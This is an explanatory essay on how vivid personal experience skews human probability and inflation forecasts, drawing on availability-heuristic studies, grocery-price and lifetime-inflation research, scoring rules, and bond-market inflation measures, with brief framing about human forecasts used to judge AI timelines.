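# How Personal Experience Skews the Human Forecasts Used to Judge AI Timelines and Risk

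## Why vivid experience changes probability estimates, and what counts as ground truth

In forecasting surveys, researchers ask people for numerical estimates, such as how much prices will rise, how likely a recession is, or when a technology will arrive. They call this elicitation when it follows a set procedure, and they score the answers against a ground truth, usually the recorded outcome. A shopper who expects prices to rise 5% over the next year can compare that guess with the official figure in twelve months. But a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work) will arrive by 2040 can't be scored until AGI arrives or 2040 passes without it. Definitions of AGI also differ between surveys, so even then people may disagree about the resolution, meaning the rule and the moment that settle a forecasting question.

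Until the outcomes are known, people use forecasts in their place, so it matters what influences those forecasts. One influence is salience, which is how strongly something stands out in memory or attention because it was frequent, recent, vivid or costly. The best-measured case is household inflation forecasts, which follow grocery prices. Psychological research on this effect dates to the early 1970s.

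### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In one study, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 favoured first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

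In another test, people listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. A separate group tried to recall the list and remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the other 20, so the names most listeners judged more numerous were also the ones people remembered better.

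Both tests have a right answer, but Tversky and Kahneman ended with unique events, such as whether a particular couple will divorce. They suggested that people judge the probability of such events by how easily they can imagine a story leading to them, and that one compelling story can keep them from thinking of others. For example, they suggested without testing it that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes viewers think such a war more likely for a while. They argued that nobody can compute the true probability of a unique event, but that one can still know which way a mental shortcut bends the estimate. Much of the case for distrusting forecasts about AI rests on that argument, which may give the direction of an error but seldom gives its size.

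### How often people think others die of what

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tried the idea on a question with public statistics behind it. They listed 41 causes of death and asked 74 people, recruited through a University of Oregon campus newspaper, how many Americans each cause killed in a year. To set the scale they supplied one true figure. Forty people learned that road accidents killed about 50,000 a year, and the other 34 learned that electrocution killed about 1,000. These are some answers from the road-accident group, as geometric means, a kind of average that damps extreme guesses:

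| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Judged deaths a year | Judged deaths relative to the usual guess for a cause that common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 times |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 times |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 times |

One of the two overlapping errors in these numbers has little to do with vividness. People guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Anchoring on the first number they saw may explain part of this, since the group shown the 50,000 figure guessed higher than the other group on 34 of the 41 causes.

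To isolate the other error, the researchers fitted a curve giving the usual guess for a cause of any given frequency, then measured how far the guesses for each cause were from it. People guessed fewer than half the real number of murders, but that was still about twice what the curve gives for a cause that common. Tornadoes and lightning are the clearest comparison, because they killed similar numbers of people and the squeeze should affect them alike. Yet people put tornado deaths at more than five times lightning deaths. In the 184 days of the local newspaper they examined, the researchers counted 36 reported tornado deaths and one from lightning.

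The evidence that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk is weaker than its fame in textbooks suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies of the same causes, from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic causes in all three, but people overestimated those causes only in the 1978 data. When he pooled the three datasets, he found moderate evidence that people misjudged dramatic and quiet causes in the same way. In every dataset, the number of cases people knew of in their own social circles predicted their judgments. Those personal cases also matched the real ranking of causes somewhat better than media coverage did. The later studies were small (45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared rank orders, which can miss finer distortions. Still, the safer reading is that people rely on what has happened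 around them, and that this serves them well when the people around them are a fair sample.

### Rare events that people have not met

People's own experiences are often not a fair sample, because rare events are missing from most people's experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds, which psychologists call making a decision from description. The other half made what psychologists call a decision from experience. They saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press drew one outcome from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked for free before choosing which gamble to play for money.

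In one problem, people chose between a 10% chance of 32 points and a sure 3 points. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, and 48% of the readers took it, compared with 20% of the samplers. Of the 25 samplers, 18 had never seen the 32 come up. In another problem, the choice was between an 80% chance of 4 points and a sure 3. Here the rare event was winning nothing, and 88% of the samplers took the gamble, compared with 36% of the readers.

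Much of this is simple arithmetic. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble whose rare outcome has a 10% chance, about 285 will see it exactly twice, the expected number, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. The students made a median of 15 draws per problem across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its odds imply. Recent draws also counted for more. The average payoffs from the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

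Hertwig and colleagues concluded that choices from experience need their own theory. Fox and Hadar disagreed in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006). Under prospect theory, the standard account of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar found that the theory fitted most of the students' choices once they replaced the true odds with the odds each student had actually seen. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them for probabilities. The stated probabilities were close to the experienced ones, with a typical gap of 0.06. So people reported what they had seen quite accurately, but their samples were misleading.

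*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience averaged 9.7 percentage points, and about 20 where one option was a sure thing. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of trials where people decided how long to sample, at least one possible outcome never came up. But some gap remained when experimenters nearly eliminated sampling error.

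Salience can therefore push an estimate up or down. People who remember a vivid case of an event tend to overestimate its probability, while people who have never experienced one may underestimate it or treat it as impossible. Tversky and Kahneman cited a study in which flood plain managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. Nobody has experienced AGI, and daily chatbot use is experience with something different. Its effect on a forecast plausibly depends on which episode the forecaster remembers, such as the chatbot finishing a day's work in an hour or inventing a source.

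### What people want forecasts for

How much the effect of salience matters depends on how the forecasts are used. It causes the most trouble in surveys about when AGI will arrive, because these use human forecasts as a stand-in for an unknown outcome, and there is no later figure to correct them.

Researchers also use human forecasts as a baseline for judging other forecasters, now often AI systems. The outcome usually becomes known, and researchers score both the humans and the AI system against it. If the humans share a bias, the AI system looks better than it would against a more accurate baseline. If the question is still open and researchers treat the human forecast as the ground truth, the AI system instead loses points where it is right and the humans are wrong.

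The remaining use of probability estimates is to inform decisions, where an error matters if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. If flood insurance costs 1% of a house's value each year, buying it saves money on average when the yearly chance of losing the house is above 1%. If the true chance is 3%, an owner who estimates 8% buys the policy, as she should, but one who estimates 0.5%, because no flood has come in her time, goes without. Central banks, unusually, have reason to measure the belief itself, errors included, because households act on the inflation they expect, whether or not they are right.

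### Two ways to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged across questions. Lower scores are better.

- Forecast 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Forecast 30%, and the event does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

The average is 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

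The Brier score squares the forecaster's error, which gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If the real chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first part, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Stating 10% when the real chance is 2% is a fivefold exaggeration, but it adds only 0.08², or 0.0064, to the expected score, the same as stating a 58% chance of heads for a fair coin. Salience could therefore greatly inflate estimates of rare dangers while barely changing the Brier score.

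For quantities such as an inflation rate, forecasters often use the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss.

- Forecast 5%, outcome 3%: a miss of 2 points.
- Forecast 2%, outcome 3%: a miss of 1 point.

The mean absolute error is 1.5 points. This measure ignores direction, so a household that is 2 points too high every year scores 2, the same as one that is 2 too high one year and 2 too low the next. The average signed error is 2 for the first household and 0 for the second. The choice of measure also matters for crowds. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) bases its model on squared error and warns that absolute error can change its conclusions.

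### Errors that averaging does not remove

A skew here means an error that many people share, so averaging their answers does not remove it. (In statistics, the word also means a lopsided distribution.) Suppose prices are going to rise 3%. Five shoppers with unrelated errors forecast 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and their average is correct. Now suppose all five have just paid far more than usual for eggs, and this adds 2 percentage points to each forecast. They forecast 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and their average is 5%. Adding five thousand more shoppers influenced by egg prices in the same way would not remove the error. The forecasts are equally spread out in both cases, so the amount of disagreement does not reveal the shared error.

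If every forecast has the same error *b* plus independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. When *b* is 2 points and *σ* is 3, the typical miss (the square root of that sum) is 3.6 points for one forecast, 2.02 for the average of a hundred, and 2.00 for the average of ten thousand.

Real crowds often share only part of their error. According to Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, if the biases of *k* judges correlate at *ρ*, the panel removes only as much bias as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Their random noise still falls to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's answer looks much steadier but is nearly as biased. Shared information has the same effect. According to *Neutral Pivoting*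 (2024), the bias it causes does not diminish as the crowd grows.

In the causes-of-death study, two groups made similar errors. They saw different reference figures, but their distances from the fitted curves correlated at 0.91 across causes. Both groups were recruited through the same campus newspaper, which may explain some of that. In a separate experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared 111 students with 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group they chose to represent the best-informed people in town. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked stroke as the more likely cause of death. Another group of students did no better after the researchers explained the bias and asked them to correct for it. Better-informed panellists may therefore share the public's errors, and if a question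 has no outcome yet, there are no true figures to check their estimates against.

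## Grocery prices, remembered inflation and household forecasts

Researchers who study household inflation forecasts have shopping records as well as data on actual inflation, so they can see part of what each household experienced before making its forecast. For most other beliefs, including beliefs about AI, researchers have to guess which experiences a person is drawing on.

Economists could use such records to test the assumption in Robert Lucas's 1970s models that people infer the state of the whole economy from the prices they come across themselves. Lucas did not mean this as a literal description of shoppers, and for decades nobody tested it on individuals.

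The official US measure, the consumer price index (CPI), averages price changes across a representative basket, weighting each item by its share of spending. By that logic, if a household spends $200 a month on petrol and $10 on eggs, a 10% rise in petrol prices should matter twenty times as much to it as a 10% rise in egg prices, however often it buys eggs. Surveys usually ask people for perceived inflation (how much they think prices changed over the past year) and expected inflation (how much they think prices will change over the next year).

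### Matching receipts to forecasts

*Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations* (D'Acunto, Malmendier and colleagues, 2021) uses a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 households, run by the market research company Nielsen, who scan the barcodes of their purchases, mostly groceries but also drugs, small appliances and electronics. In June 2015 and June 2016, the researchers sent these households a 44-question survey that included questions about perceived and expected inflation.

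D'Acunto and colleagues matched 59,126 responses to complete shopping records. The article counts these as separate individuals, but its online appendix shows that 18,373 people responded twice, so the study covers about 41,000 people. The repeat responses let the researchers compare a person with herself a year earlier.

For the 2015 survey, the researchers took every product a household had bought between June 2013 and May 2014 and compared its average price in that year with its average price in the next twelve months. They averaged these price changes across products in two ways. Their Household CPI follows the official method and weights each product by what the household spent on it, while their Frequency CPI uses the number of units the household bought. They got similar results when they counted shopping trips instead of units.

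The two indices can differ a lot for the same shopper. Take an invented household that buys five products:

| Product | Purchases a year | Yearly spending | Price change | Contribution, spending weights | Contribution, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 20 | $80 | +10% | +1.60 | +3.33 |
| Bread | 20 | $60 | +8% | +0.96 | +2.67 |
| Meat | 10 | $200 | −2% | −0.80 | −0.33 |
| Coffee | 6 | $100 | +1% | +0.20 | +0.10 |
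| Detergent | 4 | $60 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | $500 | | 2.0% | 5.8% |

Milk makes up 16% of the household's spending but a third of its purchases, so a 10% rise in its price adds 1.6 points to the index weighted by spending and 3.3 points to the one weighted by purchase frequency. The household's costs have risen by about 2%, but the prices it sees most often have risen much faster.

To see which index people's forecasts follow, D'Acunto and colleagues sorted respondents into eight equal groups by Household CPI. The group with the highest grocery inflation expected general inflation to be 0.5 percentage points higher than the group with the lowest did. Sorting the respondents by Frequency CPI instead gave a gap of 0.7 points. National inflation, which was the same for all of them, was only about 1% at the time.

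Their regressions point the same way. The numbers below show how much higher expected inflation was, in percentage points, for people whose index was one standard deviation higher:

| Comparison | Household CPI | Frequency CPI |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, no personal controls | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Between people of similar age, income, education and outlook | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| The same person in 2015 and 2016 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
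| Both indices in one regression, with controls | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The article's introduction puts the advantage of the Frequency CPI at 20–40%, while the ratios in the first three rows range from 16% to 58%. The last row is better evidence than any of these ratios because it shows that once the researchers know how often a household buys each product, knowing how much it spends on each adds nothing. The availability heuristic predicts this, since someone who buys milk twenty times a year has twenty chances to notice its price.

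### Rises count and falls don't

To see which price changes matter most, the researchers split the Frequency CPI into one index of price rises and another of price falls. People with a rises index one standard deviation higher expected 0.21 points more inflation, while the falls index had no detectable effect. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, who ran an information experiment with supermarket shoppers, had already argued that people pay more attention to price rises than to falls.

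The researchers found the same asymmetry after removing temporary sales, which shoppers might have good reason to ignore because shops often put prices back up after a week. They also found it when they ignored coupons and discounts. They tried 21 versions of household inflation in all, which raises the odds that one of them works by luck, but the result for price rises holds after a strict correction for this.

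Giving price rises more weight than price falls pushes inflation forecasts upward. Suppose half of a household's purchases go up by 5% and half go down by 5%. The basket costs about the same, but someone who counts the rises and treats the falls as no change would estimate 2.5% inflation. In the five-product basket, treating falls as no change raises the frequency-weighted figure from 5.8% to 6.1%.

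Products with volatile prices had no special influence on forecasts, and neither did the highest price a household paid during the year, though both could plausibly have stood out to shoppers. The prices of goods that people did not buy also did not help to predict forecasts, even though a shopper who gave up beef because of its price would presumably remember why. The researchers tested this only for products that a household had bought in the earlier year and then dropped, because most shoppers never look at most of the shelves.

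### Averaging a lopsided crowd

The 59,126 forecasts had a mean of 4.67% and a median of 2%. A quarter were 0% or lower, and a quarter were 6% or higher. The largest were 50%, even after the researchers replaced the most extreme 1% at each end with less extreme values. About 70% of respondents round to a multiple of 5, so many answers are probably rough impressions, such as "hardly any", "some" or "a lot", rather than precise estimates.

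Suppose ten shoppers forecast inflation of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 25%. Their mean forecast is 4.8% and their median is 2%. Removing the 25% forecast lowers the mean to 2.6% but leaves the median unchanged. Extreme forecasts don't cancel out, because many people will forecast 25% inflation and almost nobody will forecast a 25% fall in prices.

Reporting the median, as central banks often do, avoids this problem. But an error that forecasters share affects the median as well as the mean. The median forecast in the Nielsen sample was about twice the inflation rate at the time. A crowd's forecast depends on which average is reported, and here the mean and median differ by 2.67 points, several times the gap between the shoppers with the highest and lowest grocery inflation.

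### How much of a forecast comes from groceries

The link between grocery prices and inflation forecasts is statistically solid but small. Grocery inflation varies widely between households, and the standard deviation of the Household CPI is 7.1 points. A household whose groceries went up by 7 points more than average expected 0.17 points more inflation, or about 0.02 points for each extra point of grocery inflation. For the Frequency CPI, the figure is about 0.03 points. In the invented basket, switching from spending weights to frequency weights added 3.8 points to measured inflation, which would add about 0.13 points to the household's forecast at the estimated rate.

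D'Acunto and colleagues report that their regressions explain less than 10% of the variance in forecasts, and most of that comes from the other variables, such as age and income. A shift of 0.2 points, compared with a standard deviation of 8.2 points in the forecasts, accounts for (0.2/8.2)², or about 0.06% of the variance. The regression that compares the same people across the two years explains about 25%, but it gives each person a separate baseline, so the higher figure largely reflects people who answered high one year and high again the next.

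The researchers reply that survey answers are very noisy. They simulated forecasts that depended entirely on their model, then had 70% of the simulated people round to multiples of 5 and added random noise. With enough noise, the share of variation the model explained fell from 82% to 5%, much like in the real data. This defence is weaker than it sounds because their estimate of a realistic amount of noise was the variation that the model had failed to explain in the real answers. The simulation therefore shows that noise could account for the poor fit, but not that it does.

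D'Acunto and colleagues also averaged the answers within areas, which should cancel random noise. The share explained was 3% for postal areas, 33% for states and 66% for the nine large regions that the US census uses, though the last figure rests on only 18 data points. They acknowledge that averaging also cancels real personal differences that have nothing to do with groceries. Still, the share should rise this way if people in a region share an influence such as local prices, because averaging doesn't cancel shared influences.

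Three features of the study limit how well its results generalize. It covers only groceries and other scanned goods, which make up 20–25% of a household's consumption, and leaves out rent, petrol and medical bills. The average respondent was 61 years old. Inflation was also very low, which may matter most. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges (Revised)* (Pfäuti, 2025) estimates that the public's attention to inflation doubles once the rate passes 4%. Above that rate, people hear about inflation from the news and from each other, and their own receipts may influence their forecasts less, or they may read their receipts more closely. D'Acunto and colleagues leave this question open.

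The study is also observational, though the researchers addressed the most obvious alternative explanations. Stable traits such as financial literacy cannot explain why a person's forecast moved with her own grocery prices between 2015 and 2016. Another explanation is that people who expect hard times might switch to products with smaller price increases, but then their most recent purchases should predict their forecasts best, and they did not. The study provides good evidence about which prices people notice, but much weaker evidence about how much of a forecast those prices account for.

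### Inflation over a lifetime

In *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2012; journal version 2016), Malmendier and Nagel studied the inflation people experience over their whole lives, rather than over a year of shopping. They used 57 years of answers to the Michigan Survey of Consumers, a long-running US household survey, to test whether people who have lived through different inflation make different forecasts on the same day.

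They assumed that people correct their beliefs a little after each new quarter of inflation, and that the size of the correction shrinks with age:

new belief = old belief + gain × (latest inflation − old belief), where gain = θ ÷ age in quarters.

The constant θ sets how quickly old experience fades. If θ is 1, every quarter since birth counts equally, and higher values give recent years more weight. Malmendier and Nagel chose 3.044, the value that best fitted the survey answers. With θ near 3, a 50-year-old gives very little weight to the inflation of her first twelve years.

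A 30-year-old has lived 120 quarters, so her gain is 3.044/120, or 2.5%. A 70-year-old has lived 280 quarters, and his gain is 1.1%. Suppose both believe that inflation is normally 2%, and then it jumps to 10% and stays there:

| Time at 10% inflation | Belief of the person who was 30 | Belief of the person who was 70 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| One year | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Ten years | 6.7% | 4.7% |

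This is a simplified version of the full model, in which people estimate both the normal level of inflation and its persistence, meaning how much of an unusual quarter carries over into the next. They also combine their own experience with shared information, such as professional forecasts in the news. Malmendier and Nagel estimated that when two people's experience-based forecasts differ by 1 point, their survey answers differ by 0.67 points. The table's 2-point gap after ten years would therefore be roughly 1.4 points in a survey.

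Around 1980, after years of high inflation, Americans under 40 expected higher inflation than those over 60, and the gap reached almost 3 percentage points. The younger group had lived with high inflation for most of their adult lives, while the older group also remembered the lower inflation of the 1950s and 1960s. The gap did not close until the 1990s.

The researchers compared age groups within the same quarter, so anything that affected all Americans alike can't explain the differences between them. They also checked whether the results arose because older people buy different things, using a price index for the elderly and a separate series for petrol, and their estimates barely changed. *Aggregate Implications of Heterogeneous Inflation Expectations* also found, using a different survey, that people who have lived through more inflation expect more of it. But after accounting for people's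 inflation history, it found no significant difference between generations in how they responded to current information. That casts some doubt on the idea that the young learn faster because they are young.

An extra point of lifetime inflation moves a forecast far more than an extra point of grocery inflation does, which is partly reasonable. A household's grocery inflation varies a lot from year to year, so one bad year is weak evidence about national inflation, while a lifetime average that is a point higher takes years of higher inflation. Giving more weight to recent years is also reasonable when the economy keeps changing. Malmendier and Nagel calculated that households and professional forecasters both discounted old data less than the changes in inflation's behaviour would justify. But people also give extra weight to years because they lived through them, which is odd, since the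 inflation rates of the 1950s were as available to a 25-year-old in 1980 as to a 65-year-old.

Expertise does not remove the effect. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2017) applied the same approach to the committee that sets US interest rates, whose members have large research staffs and every published statistic. Members' lifetime experience of inflation still helped to predict how they voted, how tough their speeches sounded and what inflation they projected. The average experience of the members present at a meeting also helped to explain the interest rate itself, beyond what the standard formula based on economic conditions predicted.

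### Why older people reacted faster in 2021

US inflation was 1.4% in January 2021, 5.3% that June and 9% in June 2022. In the New York Federal Reserve's household survey, the median forecast of inflation over the next year had been near 3% for years. It began rising in April 2021, passed 5% and later reached 7%. According to the learning rule, beliefs should have changed slowly, and young people's should have changed most.

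Gennaioli, Leva and colleagues (2024) found in *How Inflation Expectations De-Anchor* that inflation forecasts jumped quickly. The forecasts of people over 65 rose sooner and further than those of people under 45, even though the prices of what older people bought had risen less. Older people's forecasts also rose first in the Michigan survey and in surveys from Britain, the euro area and Japan. Younger people's forecasts caught up at about the time older people's peaked.

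Their explanation is that the current situation determines which memories come to mind. In their model, people easily recall recent experiences, early ones they have gone over many times, and inflation rates close to the present rate. Closeness depends on the squared difference between the rates. When inflation is 3%, a memory of 2% inflation is (3 − 2)² = 1 unit away and a memory of 10% is 49 units away. When inflation is 8%, the distances are 36 and 4, so the 10% memory becomes easier to recall.

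A 70-year-old in 2019 therefore seldom thought about the high inflation of 1980, when she was 31, and her inflation forecast was as low as her grandson's. When prices rose quickly in 2021, the memory of 1980 came back and raised her forecast. Her grandson had no such memory, so his forecast rose only as he lived through the new inflation. On this account, an experience can have no effect on people's forecasts for forty years, until something similar happens. The flood plain managers in the Tversky and Kahneman paper, by contrast, had no large flood to recall.

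The age pattern alone doesn't rule out the learning rule, because in the full version people also learn how persistent inflation is. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that by 2009 younger Americans expected a burst of inflation to fade almost at once, while older Americans expected part of it to last. Those beliefs would have made older people react more strongly in 2021, as Gennaioli and colleagues observed. *Seemingly Anchored Inflation Expectations* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2026) uses people's memories of short-lived inflation to explain why long-run forecasts stayed stable after the pandemic. Its simulations suggest that those forecasts would become much more sensitive after another long spell of persistent inflation. Central bankers who credit their own reputation for the stability may be relying on people's memories, which can change.

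Another finding is harder to explain with any learning rule. The New York survey asks people for a single inflation forecast and also to divide 100% of probability among ranges of inflation, including deflation (a general fall in prices). Gennaioli and colleagues found that the single forecast is usually higher than the average implied by the same person's probabilities. Suppose someone forecasts 3%, but then gives a 20% chance to a 1% fall in prices, 60% to a 3% rise and 20% to a 5% rise. Those probabilities imply an average of 2.6%.

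A survey respondent may forget about deflation until a question mentions it, which then reminds her of the few times she has seen prices fall. When inflation surged, people gave deflation a much lower probability, and the forecasts implied by their probabilities rose faster than their single-number forecasts, as this memory model predicts. A person with one coherent set of beliefs would give matching answers in both formats. The outcomes that survey designers choose to list therefore affect the forecast, and this should matter at least as much for outcomes that nobody has seen.

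### Memories that researchers can plant

All the evidence so far compares people whose lives happened to differ. Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion came closer to an experiment in *Lifetime Memories of Inflation* (2023). Between November 2022 and February 2023, after inflation had passed 10% in many rich countries, they asked 10,143 people in the Netherlands to recall times in their lives when inflation had risen or fallen substantially.

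People of the same age remembered very different things, which let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the effect of age. Some put an episode in the wrong decade, and others recalled nothing. Respondents who remembered inflation falling gave lower inflation forecasts and were less certain of them. Those who remembered it rising were more confident in their forecasts, and those who remembered several rises also trusted the central bank less.

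The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of respondents to play a short forecasting game with real Dutch inflation figures. Players saw four years of data, guessed the next year's inflation, saw the answer and continued. One group played through the rising inflation that began in the late 1960s, another the falling inflation of the 1980s, and another the stable years after 2005.

People who played through falling or stable inflation changed their forecasts strongly. Playing through rising inflation had little effect, perhaps because everyone was already living through it. When the researchers recontacted 4,271 respondents months later, those who had spent a few minutes playing the chart-based 1980s game were more likely to say they remembered a period of falling inflation. The effect was similar among students in an Amsterdam laboratory, where a much longer game worked no better than a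 short one.

The game did not reproduce the greater uncertainty about the future found in people who remembered a real disinflation. The experiment is still the best evidence here that experience causes changes in forecasts, because it assigned histories to players at random. It also suggests that whether an experience misleads someone depends on the episode. A Dutch player who had just watched inflation fall in the game's 1980s history learned something true and relevant, that high inflation can end. If the researchers had shown only the 1970s to people in a calm year, the memory would have been just as true, but it might have had a much worse effect on their forecasts.

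### Households in other countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and one Dutch survey. In March and April 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, asked about 1,000 people in each of 31 countries the same questions. The results are in *A global survey of household perceptions and expectations* (2025). D'Acunto and Michael Weber, two of the economists behind the grocery study, helped design and fund the survey, so it is not a fully independent check.

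In all 29 countries that the article analyses, households expected more inflation over the next year than the current rate, and more than professionals forecast. In the richer countries their forecasts were about double the professional ones. On average about one household in five expected inflation above 15%, the same long upper tail as in the Nielsen panel. (The article leaves out Argentina and Türkiye, where expectations were much higher still.)

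People in the survey said the prices of food, groceries, oil and energy influenced their expectations most. Food mattered more in the richer countries, even though it usually has a smaller weight in their official price indices. That fits the finding that people do not weight prices by spending, although people's accounts of their own reasoning are weaker evidence than records of what they bought.

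Households that believed prices had surged more after the pandemic expected about twice as much inflation as other households. The survey cannot show which belief caused the other, and a gloomy person may exaggerate both. People in the richer countries also believed their wages had lost about 6% of their purchasing power since the pandemic, while official data show that wages had roughly kept up with prices. People get a pay rise about once a year and tend to credit it to their own hard work, but they see higher prices every week.

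People over 50 gave lower inflation forecasts than younger people, which the article attributes to their longer experience of stable inflation. In 2021, older people had raised their forecasts faster than younger people, which Gennaioli and colleagues attributed to their experience of high inflation. Both explanations may be right, since the observations are four years apart and inflation surged in between. But older people's long experience can explain either result after the fact. To predict which memories they will draw on, researchers need a model of recall, and the one by Gennaioli and colleagues can at least be tested on this point.

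People's views of inflation also draw on more than shop prices. In the Bank of Canada's survey of consumers from April and May 2026, *Results of the second-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), people named tariffs most often as a cause of inflation, and mentions of energy prices had risen sharply in three months. Price labels don't show tariffs, so shoppers must be learning about them from the news.

Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic experts to explain in their own words why inflation had surged. The households' explanations were simpler than the experts', focused more on supply problems than on demand, and often blamed politicians or policies along party lines. Their experiments showed that these explanations affect people's forecasts and how they interpret new information. Tversky and Kahneman had suspected something similar about unique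 events, where people have no past prices to remember and may have only a persuasive story to rely on.

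## Inflation forecasts by households, professionals and markets compared

Households base their inflation forecasts partly on grocery prices, old memories and stories about who is to blame. Bank economists and bond traders should forecast better, because the economists do it for a living and the traders lose money when they misjudge inflation. The economists outperformed households by a clear margin for most of the past forty years, but they did not outperform them between 2020 and 2023.

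### What each group forecasts

Gourio and Sarma (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared households with professionals over both periods. These are the main US surveys:

| Survey | Who answers | What they answer | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, Surveys of Consumers | 900 to 1,000 people a month (about 600 before 2024) | "By about what percent do you expect prices to go up/down", on average, over the next 12 months | Median |
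| New York Fed, Survey of Consumer Expectations | About 1,300 household heads, each for up to a year | Their best guess at "the rate of inflation/deflation" over the coming year, then probabilities for ranges of inflation | Median of the averages that the probabilities imply |
| Blue Chip (two monthly surveys) | Economists, many of them at investment banks | CPI inflation in each coming quarter | Consensus |
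| Survey of Professional Forecasters, Philadelphia Fed | Private-sector economists, once a quarter | Several measures of inflation | Median |

Neither household question specifies a price index, so Gourio and Sarma scored the answers against the CPI because it covers what consumers pay out of their own pockets. They interpolated the Blue Chip forecasts because economists forecast quarters, while households forecast the next twelve months.

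The wording of the question also affects the answers. In *Consumer Inflation Expectations Across Surveys and over Time*, Hajdini, Knotek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in a daily survey to be asked about either "inflation" or price changes. Those asked about price changes gave answers that averaged about three-quarters of a percentage point higher. Michigan asks about prices and New York about inflation, so on this evidence Michigan's figure should be higher. Before the pandemic it was lower, which suggests that something else had the opposite effect. One possible cause is that the New York survey was online, while Michigan's respondents spoke to an interviewer until 2024. In the later part of Michigan's own parallel tests, online answers were a few percentage points higher. Another possible cause is that Michigan gives anyone who answers 5% or more a chance to revise, and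 most people who revise lower their answer.

### Why a market price is not a pure forecast

Analysts infer bond investors' inflation forecasts from the yields on two kinds of US government bond. An ordinary (nominal) Treasury bond pays fixed dollar amounts, while the payments on a Treasury inflation-protected security, or TIPS, rise with the CPI. The gap between their yields is breakeven inflation, the inflation rate at which both bonds would earn the same. If an ordinary ten-year bond yields 4.0% and a ten-year TIPS yields 1.7%, the breakeven is 2.3%. The Federal Reserve's *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* gives daily breakeven figures, with a warning that risk premiums may also affect them.

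Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, show what else is in the gap:

- nominal yield = real yield + expected inflation + inflation risk premium
- TIPS yield = real yield + liquidity premium
- breakeven = nominal yield − TIPS yield = expected inflation + inflation risk premium − liquidity premium

The inflation risk premium is the extra yield investors demand on nominal bonds for the risk that inflation erodes their fixed payments. Its sign depends on whether inflation tends to be high or low when the economy is weak. In the 1970s and 1980s, investors feared high inflation in a weak economy, which would reduce the value of nominal bonds just when people needed the money, so the premium was large. In recent decades they have worried more about low inflation in a weak economy. Nominal bonds do well in that case, so investors may accept a premium near or below zero.

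The liquidity premium is the extra yield investors want for holding TIPS, which are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries. It was high when the Treasury first issued TIPS and jumped in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, as investors rushed into ordinary Treasuries.

Suppose the 2.3% breakeven consists of 2.2% expected inflation, plus a 0.3-point risk premium, minus a 0.2-point liquidity premium. It then overstates expected inflation by only 0.1 points. If a panic raises the liquidity premium to 1.2 points, the breakeven falls to 1.3% even though investors still expect the same inflation.

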